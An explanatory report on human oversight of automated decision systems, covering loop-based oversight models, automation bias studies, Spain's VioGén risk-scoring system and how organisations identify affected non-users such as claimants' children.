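# Human error and affected third parties in the oversight of automated decisions

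## What is human oversight of automated decisions, and what kind of person does it assume?

Human oversight of automated decisions is the assigned work of monitoring a system that makes or recommends decisions about people, and intervening to reduce the harm it may cause. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and welfare agencies to assess claims. Where the software might be wrong or unfair, lawmakers and managers often ask that a person check it, and then count the check as a safeguard. How much protection the check provides depends on what that person is able to do and on what counts as an automated decision, which is not fully settled.

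### Automated decisions and decision support

Canada's federal government has one of the broadest definitions of an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines it as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Systems that use fixed rules rather than artificial intelligence can qualify, as can systems that don't make the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system contributes to it, such as by producing a score or summary that an officer reads before deciding. The definition therefore covers software that reviews benefit claims and recommends approval or denial to an officer. It excludes a check that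 only applies an age limit set by regulation, because the check doesn't replace anyone's judgment.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, is more hesitant to call decision support systems automated decision-making. Its September 2025 briefing, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, describes them as tools that make recommendations and leave the final choice to a person, and classes them as partially automated. The briefing also warns against believing that no automated decision takes place as long as a human supervises.

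The distinction between decision support and automated decision-making is hard to maintain in practice. In an invented example, a welfare office receives 10,000 claims a month. Software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a caseworker confirms or overrides each recommendation. 500 of the recommendations are wrong. Some would refuse money to people entitled to it, and others would pay people who are not. On paper this is decision support. But one caseworker with a 160-hour month would have just under a minute per claim and might well confirm everything. The outcomes would then be the same as if the software had decided alone, including all 500 errors, and the office could still truthfully report that a person took every decision.

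Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, used the term quasi-automation for an otherwise fully automated process in which a person serves as a rubber stamp. In one of his cases, software generates leads on airline passengers from booking records and social media data and sends them to border police. Officers may in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner argued that in practice they search whomever the software picks, partly because the police also use the searches to test how well the software works. His evidence on that point was thin, resting largely on conversations with people who knew the field, so the case is better read as a plausible account than as a measurement.

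The seven signs he proposed for recognising quasi-automation are more useful. The person has little time, poor qualifications for the task, heavy personal liability if something goes wrong, and little support in a draining job. The person adapts to the system, which should have been built around them. Relevant information is missing, and the person lacks the authority to change the decision or almost never uses it.

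That last sign can mislead, because a good reviewer and a bad one can agree with the software equally often. In the welfare office, the software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, so a perfect caseworker would agree with it 9,500 times. A caseworker who overrode 500 claims at random would agree just as often, but would correct only about 25 of the wrong recommendations and spoil about 475 right ones. That would leave about 950 errors, compared with 500 from the software alone. Two other figures are needed to distinguish these caseworkers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. The perfect caseworker has a catch rate of 100% and a false override rate of 0%, while both rates are about 5% for the random one.

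Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it ran on its own and arrange oversight accordingly. This seems sound, though it does not specify how heavy the reliance must be. Such reliance is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

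### In, on and over the loop

People who write about oversight mostly sort it by where the human stands relative to a "loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the term to control engineering, and it fits decisions about people poorly. In a robot, sensors report the effect of each movement back to the controller, and an engineer can place a person in that loop. A refused welfare claim produces no such feedback, so information about a mistaken refusal is unlikely to reach the software or the caseworker unless the claimant complains.

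Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, drop the spatial picture and ask a causal question: would there still be a decision if the person did nothing? If not, the person is in the loop, and works as a gate. If the decision would go ahead anyway but the person could stop or change it, the person is on the loop, and works as a switch. A person over the loop sets goals and limits in advance or reviews results in bulk, and so changes future decisions without touching the present one. (Baum and Laux count this as a further, slower or earlier way of being on the loop. The separate name is handy because the work is so different.)

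Their example of a self-driving car covers all three. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car waits for confirmation before making one. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could intervene, but the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, and to that extent is over the loop.

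The change from gate to switch can look small. Suppose the welfare office changes one rule, so that each recommendation takes effect after a day unless the caseworker objects. The screen and the claims stay the same, but when a caseworker falls behind, refusals now go out unread instead of joining a backlog. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop, where the system acts unless someone intervenes. One, from the energy industry, described building up confidence and then "incrementally" releasing the human.

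Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that a person isn't an overseer just because the process requires their approval. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to watch the process from outside and step in. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three American law professors, deliberately use a broader definition. They count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as a human in the loop, however ineffective that person is, because the law regularly puts people in that position without making sure they can do the job. The two groups largely agree on the facts, including that a person can approve every output without overseeing anything. They disagree about whether "oversight" means being assigned to oversee or doing it effectively. It is simpler to use the word for the assignment and to ask separately what makes the work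 effective, a question on which definitions differ.

### The people around a decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the assignment of people to oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate and train people. It separates the task layer, where people do the work with the system's help, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it.

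In the welfare office, the clerk who enters claims and starts the assessment is an operator, someone who runs the system as part of the job. The caseworker is a reviewer, an overseer who checks individual outputs and can confirm or override them. Other overseers don't look at individual claims. An analyst might track the monthly refusal rate and have the software retrained when the rate drifts, which Gaube and colleagues would class as systemic oversight. A compliance officer makes sure the office follows the law.

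Outside the office, the claimant is the decision subject, the person about whom the office decides. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant's children also go without, and so perhaps does a landlord waiting for the rent. All of them are affected non-users, meaning they bear consequences of the system without operating it. The office has a file on the claimant, but the others may not appear in its records, so designers need separate methods to find them.

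One person can hold several of these roles. In a small office, the caseworker may also enter the claims and then review a recommendation based on those entries. Roles overlap in hospitals too. Gaube and colleagues place a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool in the task layer, but they call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. Baum and Laux argue that taking part in the work keeps a person engaged and familiar with it, but may reduce the distance that a critical check requires. If the office cannot separate the roles, they suggest adding an independent overseer higher up or designing the system to show where the reviewer's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

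### The idealised operator

Rules on oversight tend to include little about the person who will do it. Crootof and colleagues attribute this to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers see that software handles repetition well and that people handle context well, and conclude that combining them will provide both strengths. This is true only if the person is able to do their part very well.

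Even the EDPS defines an operator in ideal terms, as someone properly trained to supervise the system and with enough authority to override it. Much of its briefing then gives reasons to doubt that operators have this training and authority. It lists twelve flawed assumptions: two about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave. Sorted by what they require of the person, they describe an idealised operator who is attentive, competent, informed, empowered and well motivated. The briefing's cases show that each of these qualities can be missing, but they are illustrations, several of them taken from press reports, and cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

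Most obviously, oversight requires the person to stay attentive. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators said the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone at the time, and they also faulted Uber for doing too little to guard against such distraction. A welfare caseworker with 500 claims to get through in a day is likewise expected to give the 400th the same care as the first.

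Competence means knowing when and how to step in. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges received scores for the risk of severe violence between partners, reportedly without enough training to interpret them, and in some instances just followed the recommendation. Overseers also need information they can use. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, but advisers saw the result in a form that made it hard to judge whether it suited the person in front of them. Adding explanations to the output may not solve this problem. The EDPS points out that explanations mostly clarify routine cases and can create false confidence in the unusual ones where a check matters most.

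Some of the Polish advisers also lacked the authority, in practice, to override a classification. They were formally allowed to, but their local managers discouraged or forbade it, fearing scrutiny from above. Formal authority is easy to write into a procedure, which may be why rule-makers so readily assume that overseers can use it.

Meeting the fifth demand, for fitting motives, depends largely on employers, whose incentives can lead staff to review decisions poorly even if they wish no one harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. By the EDPS's account, many passed them on without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

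Oversight requires all five qualities at once. A caseworker who notices a wrong refusal, understands the rule and has the documents will still confirm the refusal if the team leader forbids overrides.

### Bainbridge's argument

Doubts about human oversight are older than most of the software being overseen. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, and defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, described it more bluntly as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

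Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which there may be little support. The main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also needs more skill than usual when the system fails, because the process is then behaving oddly.

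Monitoring is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers may require operators to keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge argued that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

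She called the next irony more serious and concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than a person can and weighs more factors by more exact criteria, so no one can follow along in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator can judge even that.

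It is debatable how much of this applies to a welfare office. Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process in which almost nothing went wrong, whereas the caseworker reads separate files, and one recommendation in twenty is wrong. Her description of the task as "impossible" also assumes that people judge worse than the machine. An office may instead have bought its software for speed, in which case its caseworkers could judge the claims perfectly well if they had the time. The obstacle would then be cost. At ten minutes a claim, checking all 10,000 properly would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of more than ten full-time caseworkers, and the office presumably bought the software to avoid paying for them.

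## Who is affected by an automated decision without using the system, and how are they identified?

The caseworkers in the welfare office use the software, but its errors do them little harm. A wrong refusal harms the claimant and anyone who depends on the claimant's money. Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To apply that standard, the office has to know whom its errors can harm, including people it has never dealt with.

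### Kinds of affected non-user

Decision subjects are the easiest affected people to identify, though a single decision may have two. When police assess how likely a man is to attack his former partner again, they decide both how closely to watch him and how much protection to give her.

The decision affects other people through their relationship to its subject. Besides a claimant's children, these include a partner who takes on the debts and a carer who may lose an allowance that depends on the claim.

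A system can also do harm by wrongly finding no risk. The victim may be the decision subject, such as a patient whose tumour the software fails to detect, or someone else. For example, a court may release a defendant with a low risk score who then attacks a stranger who was never in the file. These errors are easy to miss because no action follows, so nobody has a reason to look again until the harm happens. A false alarm, by contrast, usually leads to a refusal or a search, which the person concerned can dispute.

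Bystanders have no connection with the decision subject and are simply within reach. The pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe was one. (Bystanders make mistakes too, which designers have to allow for.)

Some harm is visible only in aggregate. Suppose the welfare software wrongly refuses 2% of claimants with steady wages and 6% of those with irregular wages. Each wrongly refused claimant sees only their own refusal, and a caseworker reading files one by one wouldn't notice the difference either. Finding it requires comparing the two groups, which is a job for an overseer over the loop.

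### Spain's VioGén system

VioGén, which Spanish police use to score the risk of repeat domestic violence, involves nearly all of these people. The interior ministry launched it in July 2007 throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form about the two of them and the violence so far. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) lists 35 risk indicators in the version police had used since 2019. The software adds up the weighted answers and turns the total into a risk level.

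A woman's protection depends on the risk level the algorithm assigns her. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a high score brought police patrols and tracking of the man's movements, and an extreme one could bring 24-hour surveillance. Women with low scores mostly got follow-up calls.

The woman neither operates the system nor is the person whose behaviour it predicts. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol that police now follow, requires officers to complete the form themselves and never leave it to the victim. Yet she bears the worst consequences when the score is too low. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman whose score required a police follow-up within 30 days, but who was killed before then. A high score would have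 brought the follow-up within a week, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

Children are also affected. Europa Press' *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.972 casos activos* (2026) reported that the woman had children in her care in 54,968 of the 106,972 cases active in October 2026, just over half. Some mothers Eticas interviewed had put off going to the police because of their children. A restraining order would keep the father away from the mother, but he might still have visiting rights and see the children without her there.

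The officer who reads the score can raise the risk level but not lower it, so a man whose score is too high has to wait for a later reassessment to bring it down. This rule guards against missed risks but allows more false alarms.

It is not certain how often officers use this power. The audit says that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, and concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal oversight. But Eticas took the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the 2019 questionnaire by five years. A high agreement rate also doesn't prove deference by itself. The audit cites a 2020 observation that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, which would be better evidence of deference, but it gives no numbers for this.

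Eticas never got access to the ministry's data, so it used court records and interviews. The records covered 126 women whose partners or former partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after they had gone to the police. Only 55 of the women had a protection order. Of the 100 women with children, 48 had one, compared with 6 of the 21 without children. Eticas concluded that VioGén gave women without children lower scores, but the records don't show this, because judges grant protection orders and the figures therefore reflect the whole chain of decisions, as Eticas acknowledges elsewhere in the audit. With only 21 women in the smaller group, the gap could also be due to chance.

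Of 31 women interviewed about being assessed by VioGén, 35% had not learned their risk level from the police. One thought VioGén calculated the distance for a restraining order. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, which many had to answer in shock just after an attack. A survivors' foundation recruited the women, so these percentages may not hold for other women. Eticas also found that the ministry had never approached women's organisations about the system's design or later changes.

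A woman's protection also depends on where the system's designers set the cut-off points between levels. They chose these partly to match the number of women at each level to the available police resources. A woman whose score is near a cut-off is therefore affected by the resources the police had when the designers set it. In 2021, about 13% of active cases scored medium or above. Eticas inferred that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of effective protection, but that seems too strong because the cut-offs stay fixed while the system runs.

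The system may also underestimate the danger to a whole group. Foreign-born women appeared to suffer fewer repeat attacks, and Martinez, Garcia and colleagues asked whether they were really safer or just went back to the police less often, in which case the data would understate their risk and they would get too little protection. The researchers examined killings from 2015 to 2021 in which the woman had previously reported violence. They found five times as many victims among foreign-born women as among those born in Spain, presumably relative to population, since Spanish victims outnumber foreign ones in the audit's records. This evidence is indirect, but it makes it hard to believe that foreign-born women were safer. The researchers' remedy was a separate homicide scale, which the ministry had added in 2019 to flag potentially lethal cases to the courts.

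The ministry has since changed the system considerably. It introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to a notice from the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), and a new protocol took effect in mid-2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) linked the overhaul to questions about how well the system worked.

The protocol abolished the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", which had covered 45% of active cases in 2021. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explained that some women with that label had later suffered serious attacks. The change removes a false reassurance, but calling a woman's risk low does not in itself give her more protection. Police must now tell her her risk level, in a form that leaves a legal record, and name the main indicators and dangers in her case. They can wait until the first follow-up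 assessment to do this, which is due within 15 days if the risk is medium or higher. Officers can still raise the score but not lower it.

RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Women and lawyers had told Eticas years earlier that the questionnaire gave too little weight to non-physical violence. For the new assessment, the ministry drew on dozens of murders and attempted murders (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026). The next government will have to put the protocol into effect.

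It is unclear whether any of this prevents violence. Juan Jose Medina Ariza, a crime researcher quoted in The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), called the question "the gigantic elephant in the room" for all such tools. The cleanest test would compare women whose protection follows the score with a control group whose protection doesn't, but researchers have ruled out such a group on legal and ethical grounds.

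### Methods for identifying affected people

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else affected by its use. A claimant who reads a refusal letter from the software arguably interacts with its output, and so would count as a direct stakeholder even without using the software. The claimant's children would be indirect stakeholders.

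Designers start from a value, a technology or a setting, and list the people who would use the system and those it would affect without their using it. They write down how each group could benefit or suffer, connect these effects to values such as privacy or autonomy, and look for conflicts. Then they test the list through interviews, surveys or observation, and examine which technical features support or undermine the values. The method therefore includes consultation, but no law requires designers to use the method.

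Friedman and colleagues have shown that designers can consult people who are affected by a system without using it. In one project, a camera filmed a public plaza and a large screen in an office above displayed the live picture. The researchers surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, then interviewed 120 people, some of them watching in the office and others on view outside. Most wanted some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men had concerns. A designer who consulted only the office workers would have missed the views of the people being filmed.

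Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a similar exercise. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt from this requirement.

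The organisation records how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It names the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk. It also describes its human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

"Likely to affect" is broad enough to include a claimant's children, but the organisation decides whom to count. The article doesn't require it to consult any of these people. A recital, which is explanatory and not binding, suggests involving their representatives where appropriate. Little is known about how this works in practice. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it.

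The EU AI Act lists police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, but only if they count as AI. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad stresses that VioGén-2 does not use machine learning, and it is debatable whether a weighted questionnaire is AI under the Act. If it is not, the high-risk rules would not cover VioGén-2, although the women it assesses would be in the same danger.

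ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard from 2025, recommends that organisations developing or using AI document the people a system directly affects, other interested parties, and the foreseeable benefits and harms, including those from failures and misuse. It treats individuals, groups and society separately, so the record can include harms that are visible only in aggregate. It also covers when to repeat the assessment and who should approve it. Organisations can consult affected people, but the standard cannot require them to do so or to publish their findings, so outsiders have little evidence of how well they follow it.

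Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is compulsory for systems under the federal directive on automated decision-making, whether or not they use AI. A department answers more than a hundred questions about a system's risks and its own precautions. These include whether clients are particularly vulnerable, how a decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects would last, and whether the department could reverse them. The department does not have to draw up a full list of affected people.

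The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels, from little to very high, and the directive sets stricter requirements for the higher levels. If the precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, the department takes 15% off its risk score, which would move a system at 55% of the maximum risk score from Level III to Level II. Consulting people inside and outside government earns some of those points, even if it doesn't change the design. Departments must publish their results, so this method is the easiest of the four to inspect, but they have published few assessments compared with the number of automated tools they use.

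### An affected-party table for the welfare office

The table applies the same questions to the welfare office, whose software makes 500 wrong recommendations in 10,000 claims a month, and assumes that the caseworker confirms the wrong ones. The entries are judgments about an invented office, and a real office would need to check them with the people concerned.

| Who | What harms them | How badly | Would they know? | Could they object? |
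|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant entitled to money | Wrong refusal | Severe: lost income, debt, perhaps eviction | They know of the refusal, but perhaps not that it is wrong | Yes, if they understand how and act in time |
| Claimant not entitled to money | Wrong payment | Moderate to severe if the office reclaims a large sum | Often only when the demand arrives | Yes, but after spending the money |
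| Claimant's children | Wrong refusal to a parent | Severe: missed meals or a forced move may have lasting effects | They notice the shortage, but seldom its cause | Only through an adult |
| Partner or carer | Wrong refusal to the claimant | Moderate to severe: shared debts or a lost allowance | Usually, if the claimant tells them | Rarely in their own name |
| Landlord | Wrong refusal to a tenant | Usually moderate: late rent | They see the arrears, but not the cause | No |
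| Other claimants in the queue | Slow checking of earlier claims | Mild to severe, depending on their savings | They know they are waiting, but not why | They can complain about the delay |
| Claimants with irregular wages, as a group | More wrong refusals than others get | Severe for each person refused, and repeated every month | Not without the office's totals | Each can contest a refusal, but hardly the pattern |
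| Taxpayers | Wrong payments | Slight for each person | Only if someone publishes the losses | Only through politics |

People waiting in the queue are included because careful checking can harm them too. An office that doubles the time it spends on each claim without hiring anyone may correct more refusals but leave other families without money for longer.

The table also shows how little of the harm the office's own files would reveal. Suppose half of the 500 errors are wrong refusals and each of those claimants supports one other person. The refusals then harm 500 people, and only 250 of them are claimants. The children are among the worst affected and have the least chance of objecting, so the office can't rely on complaints to find them. (How claimants can get an explanation and challenge a refusal is a separate matter.)

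### Where the list ends, and whether consultation changes anything

The table could also include the children's school and the bank to which the landlord owes money. Friedman and colleagues conceded that some designs could make everyone an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb was to give priority to people a system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

That rule becomes more precise if the people affected are ranked by how severe the harm to them would be and how hard it would be to undo. An eviction is both serious and hard to undo, so the refused claimant and the children go at the top of the list. The landlord will probably get the rent later and can go further down. The office could use this ranking to decide which claims a caseworker checks. In 160 hours a month, at ten minutes per claim, one caseworker can check 960 claims properly, and the office might reserve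 those checks for proposed refusals to families with children. The list can end when adding another entry would no longer change the system's design or the checking.

I would not expect ranking to solve the whole problem.

The people who estimate the harm usually want to use the system, and they cannot rank someone they have not thought of. VioGén's scores, for instance, leave out women whose abuse the police never learn about. Once officers know of the violence, they must assess the woman even if nobody has filed a complaint. In the audit's court records, 347 of the women killed between 2009 and 2019 had made no earlier report, nearly three times as many as had made one.

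Asking affected people is the obvious way to find such gaps. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) counts the relationship between professionals and the people their decisions affect as part of oversight. But an organisation can listen without changing anything. Eticas contacted the Spanish interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after asking a member of parliament for help. Eticas later offered a free, confidential audit. By Eticas's account, the ministry received its suggestions well but did not act on them.

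The ministry later abolished the "no appreciable risk" level and required police to tell women their scores. Both changes addressed complaints in the audit. The timing doesn't prove that the audit caused the changes. Public criticism and the ministry's own case reviews may have mattered more.

This would be easier to judge if an organisation had to record each request made during consultation, who made it, and what the organisation changed in response or why it changed nothing. The organisation could still reject every request, but an auditor or a court could examine its reasons. Article 27 does not require such a record, and Canada's form gives credit for the consultation itself.

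Outsiders would also need access to the record. In November 2026, Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to hand over records of technical incidents in VioGén and VioGén-2, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026).

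## Why do people miss the errors of automated systems?

When an automated system wrongly refuses a family's welfare claim, the caseworker who reviews the refusal determines whether it reaches the family. The caseworker may not read the file closely, or may read it without recognising the mistake. Psychologists have mostly studied these failures, which lie with the person. But a caseworker may also recognise the mistake and confirm the refusal anyway, because of the time, targets and authority that come with the job. Training the caseworker won't correct this failure, because it comes from the job.

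### Long watches and rare errors

People who watch for an infrequent event get worse at noticing it over time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it explains the half-hour limit on effective monitoring that Bainbridge described. They disagree about whether it happens because sustained concentration uses up a limited capacity, in which case rest should help, or because the task is dull and attention drifts, in which case the person monitoring needs more to do. Either way, that person can be looking straight at the screen when the system fails and not notice.

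The problem is worst for an overseer on the loop, who has nothing to do until an exception occurs. The caseworker at least has to act on every claim, although this can become automatic too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The agent keeps asking for permission, and its users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

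Rare errors are hard to catch even for a fresh reviewer. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one. Wanting more evidence is partly sound reasoning. Suppose the caseworker notices an unusual date on a claim, and such dates are four times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. If the office has one wrong recommendation for every 19 right ones, the date raises the probability of an error from 5% to about 17%. If half of all recommendations were wrong, the same date would raise it to 80%. A sensible caseworker with no time to investigate would confirm the recommendation in the first case and override it in the second.

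This makes it hard to apply laboratory results to ordinary work. In a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists reading mammograms in the usual way found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026). *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to examine how high prevalence affects radiologists. Most experimenters include many targets for a more practical reason. At the natural rate, a reader would have to go through thousands of images to see a few dozen cancers. Catch rates from such experiments are therefore probably too high for workplaces where errors are rare.

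### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, or may overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the first form by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

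| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, followed more than half of the wrong suggestions to a wrong category. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for further tests.

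The drop probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, and part of the drop may have occurred because right advice helped them. Sánchez adds that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

Image difficulty is less likely to explain the errors in a simpler experiment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted patterns by their mix of dark and light cells. The task was easy, and people who had the AI's advice made almost no mistakes on most patterns. They made most of their errors on the one kind of pattern where the advice was wrong, and people working without the AI made fewer errors on that kind.

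Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment on the second form, overlooking what the machine did not flag. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. This comparison does include unaided reading, so it is better evidence that the absence of a prompt led readers to miss cancers. But the experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

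### Is it the machine, or any advice?

The term "automation bias" suggests that people defer to machines in particular. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the stated source of a piece of advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. A list next to the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so a fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one correct answer, so the suggestion was too generous and a fair mark was 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

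When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. That is a raw difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap for the AI label, based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

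The suggested mark was three points too low and the teachers had the correct answers in front of them, yet nearly half of the error remained even when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark. Most of the remaining error therefore had nothing to do with the AI label, though some teachers may mark more strictly than the checklist implies. Sánchez reports a similar result from medicine, where the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what people call automation bias may therefore be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

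It is less clear why teachers let the harsh AI marks stand more often. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying a choice already made. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

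Whether an error raises or lowers a mark matters a great deal to the student. When a teacher lets a mark that is too harsh stand, it harms a student who never used the grading system and may not know it was involved.

### Complacency under workload

A caseworker who has confirmed a hundred correct recommendations in a row has some reason to skip the checks on the next one, especially when other work is waiting. Researchers call this complacency. It overlaps with automation bias, but a complacent reviewer doesn't look at the evidence, whereas a biased one may look at it and give it too little weight. Mitchell and colleagues note that mental overload makes both problems worse. Spanish police reportedly relied more on VioGén's scores during the pandemic, which is consistent with this effect.

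Reviewers may also check a prediction less carefully when the system reports high confidence in it. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This saves time when the confidence is justified, but it also means that the most confident errors receive the least scrutiny. An office that displays confidence figures to help its caseworkers may therefore make those errors harder to catch.

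### Selective adherence

People may follow an automated system's advice when it fits a stereotype they already hold and question it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in their work on public-sector decisions, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites. The recommendation gives reviewers a respectable reason for a conclusion they were already inclined to reach, so they aren't deferring to the machine as such.

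Suppose the welfare software wrongly refuses 100 claimants from each of two neighbourhoods, and the caseworker thinks of one neighbourhood as honest and the other as prone to fraud. The caseworker corrects 70 of the refusals in the first and 30 in the second. The overall catch rate is 50%, which does not show this difference. The review has reduced the number of errors but made their distribution less fair, since 30 wrong refusals remain in the first neighbourhood and 70 in the second. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, likewise warns that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

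Telling caseworkers to trust the software less would not prevent this. They already distrust it when it recommends paying someone they suspect, and may then refuse a valid claim.

### Distrust and needless overrides

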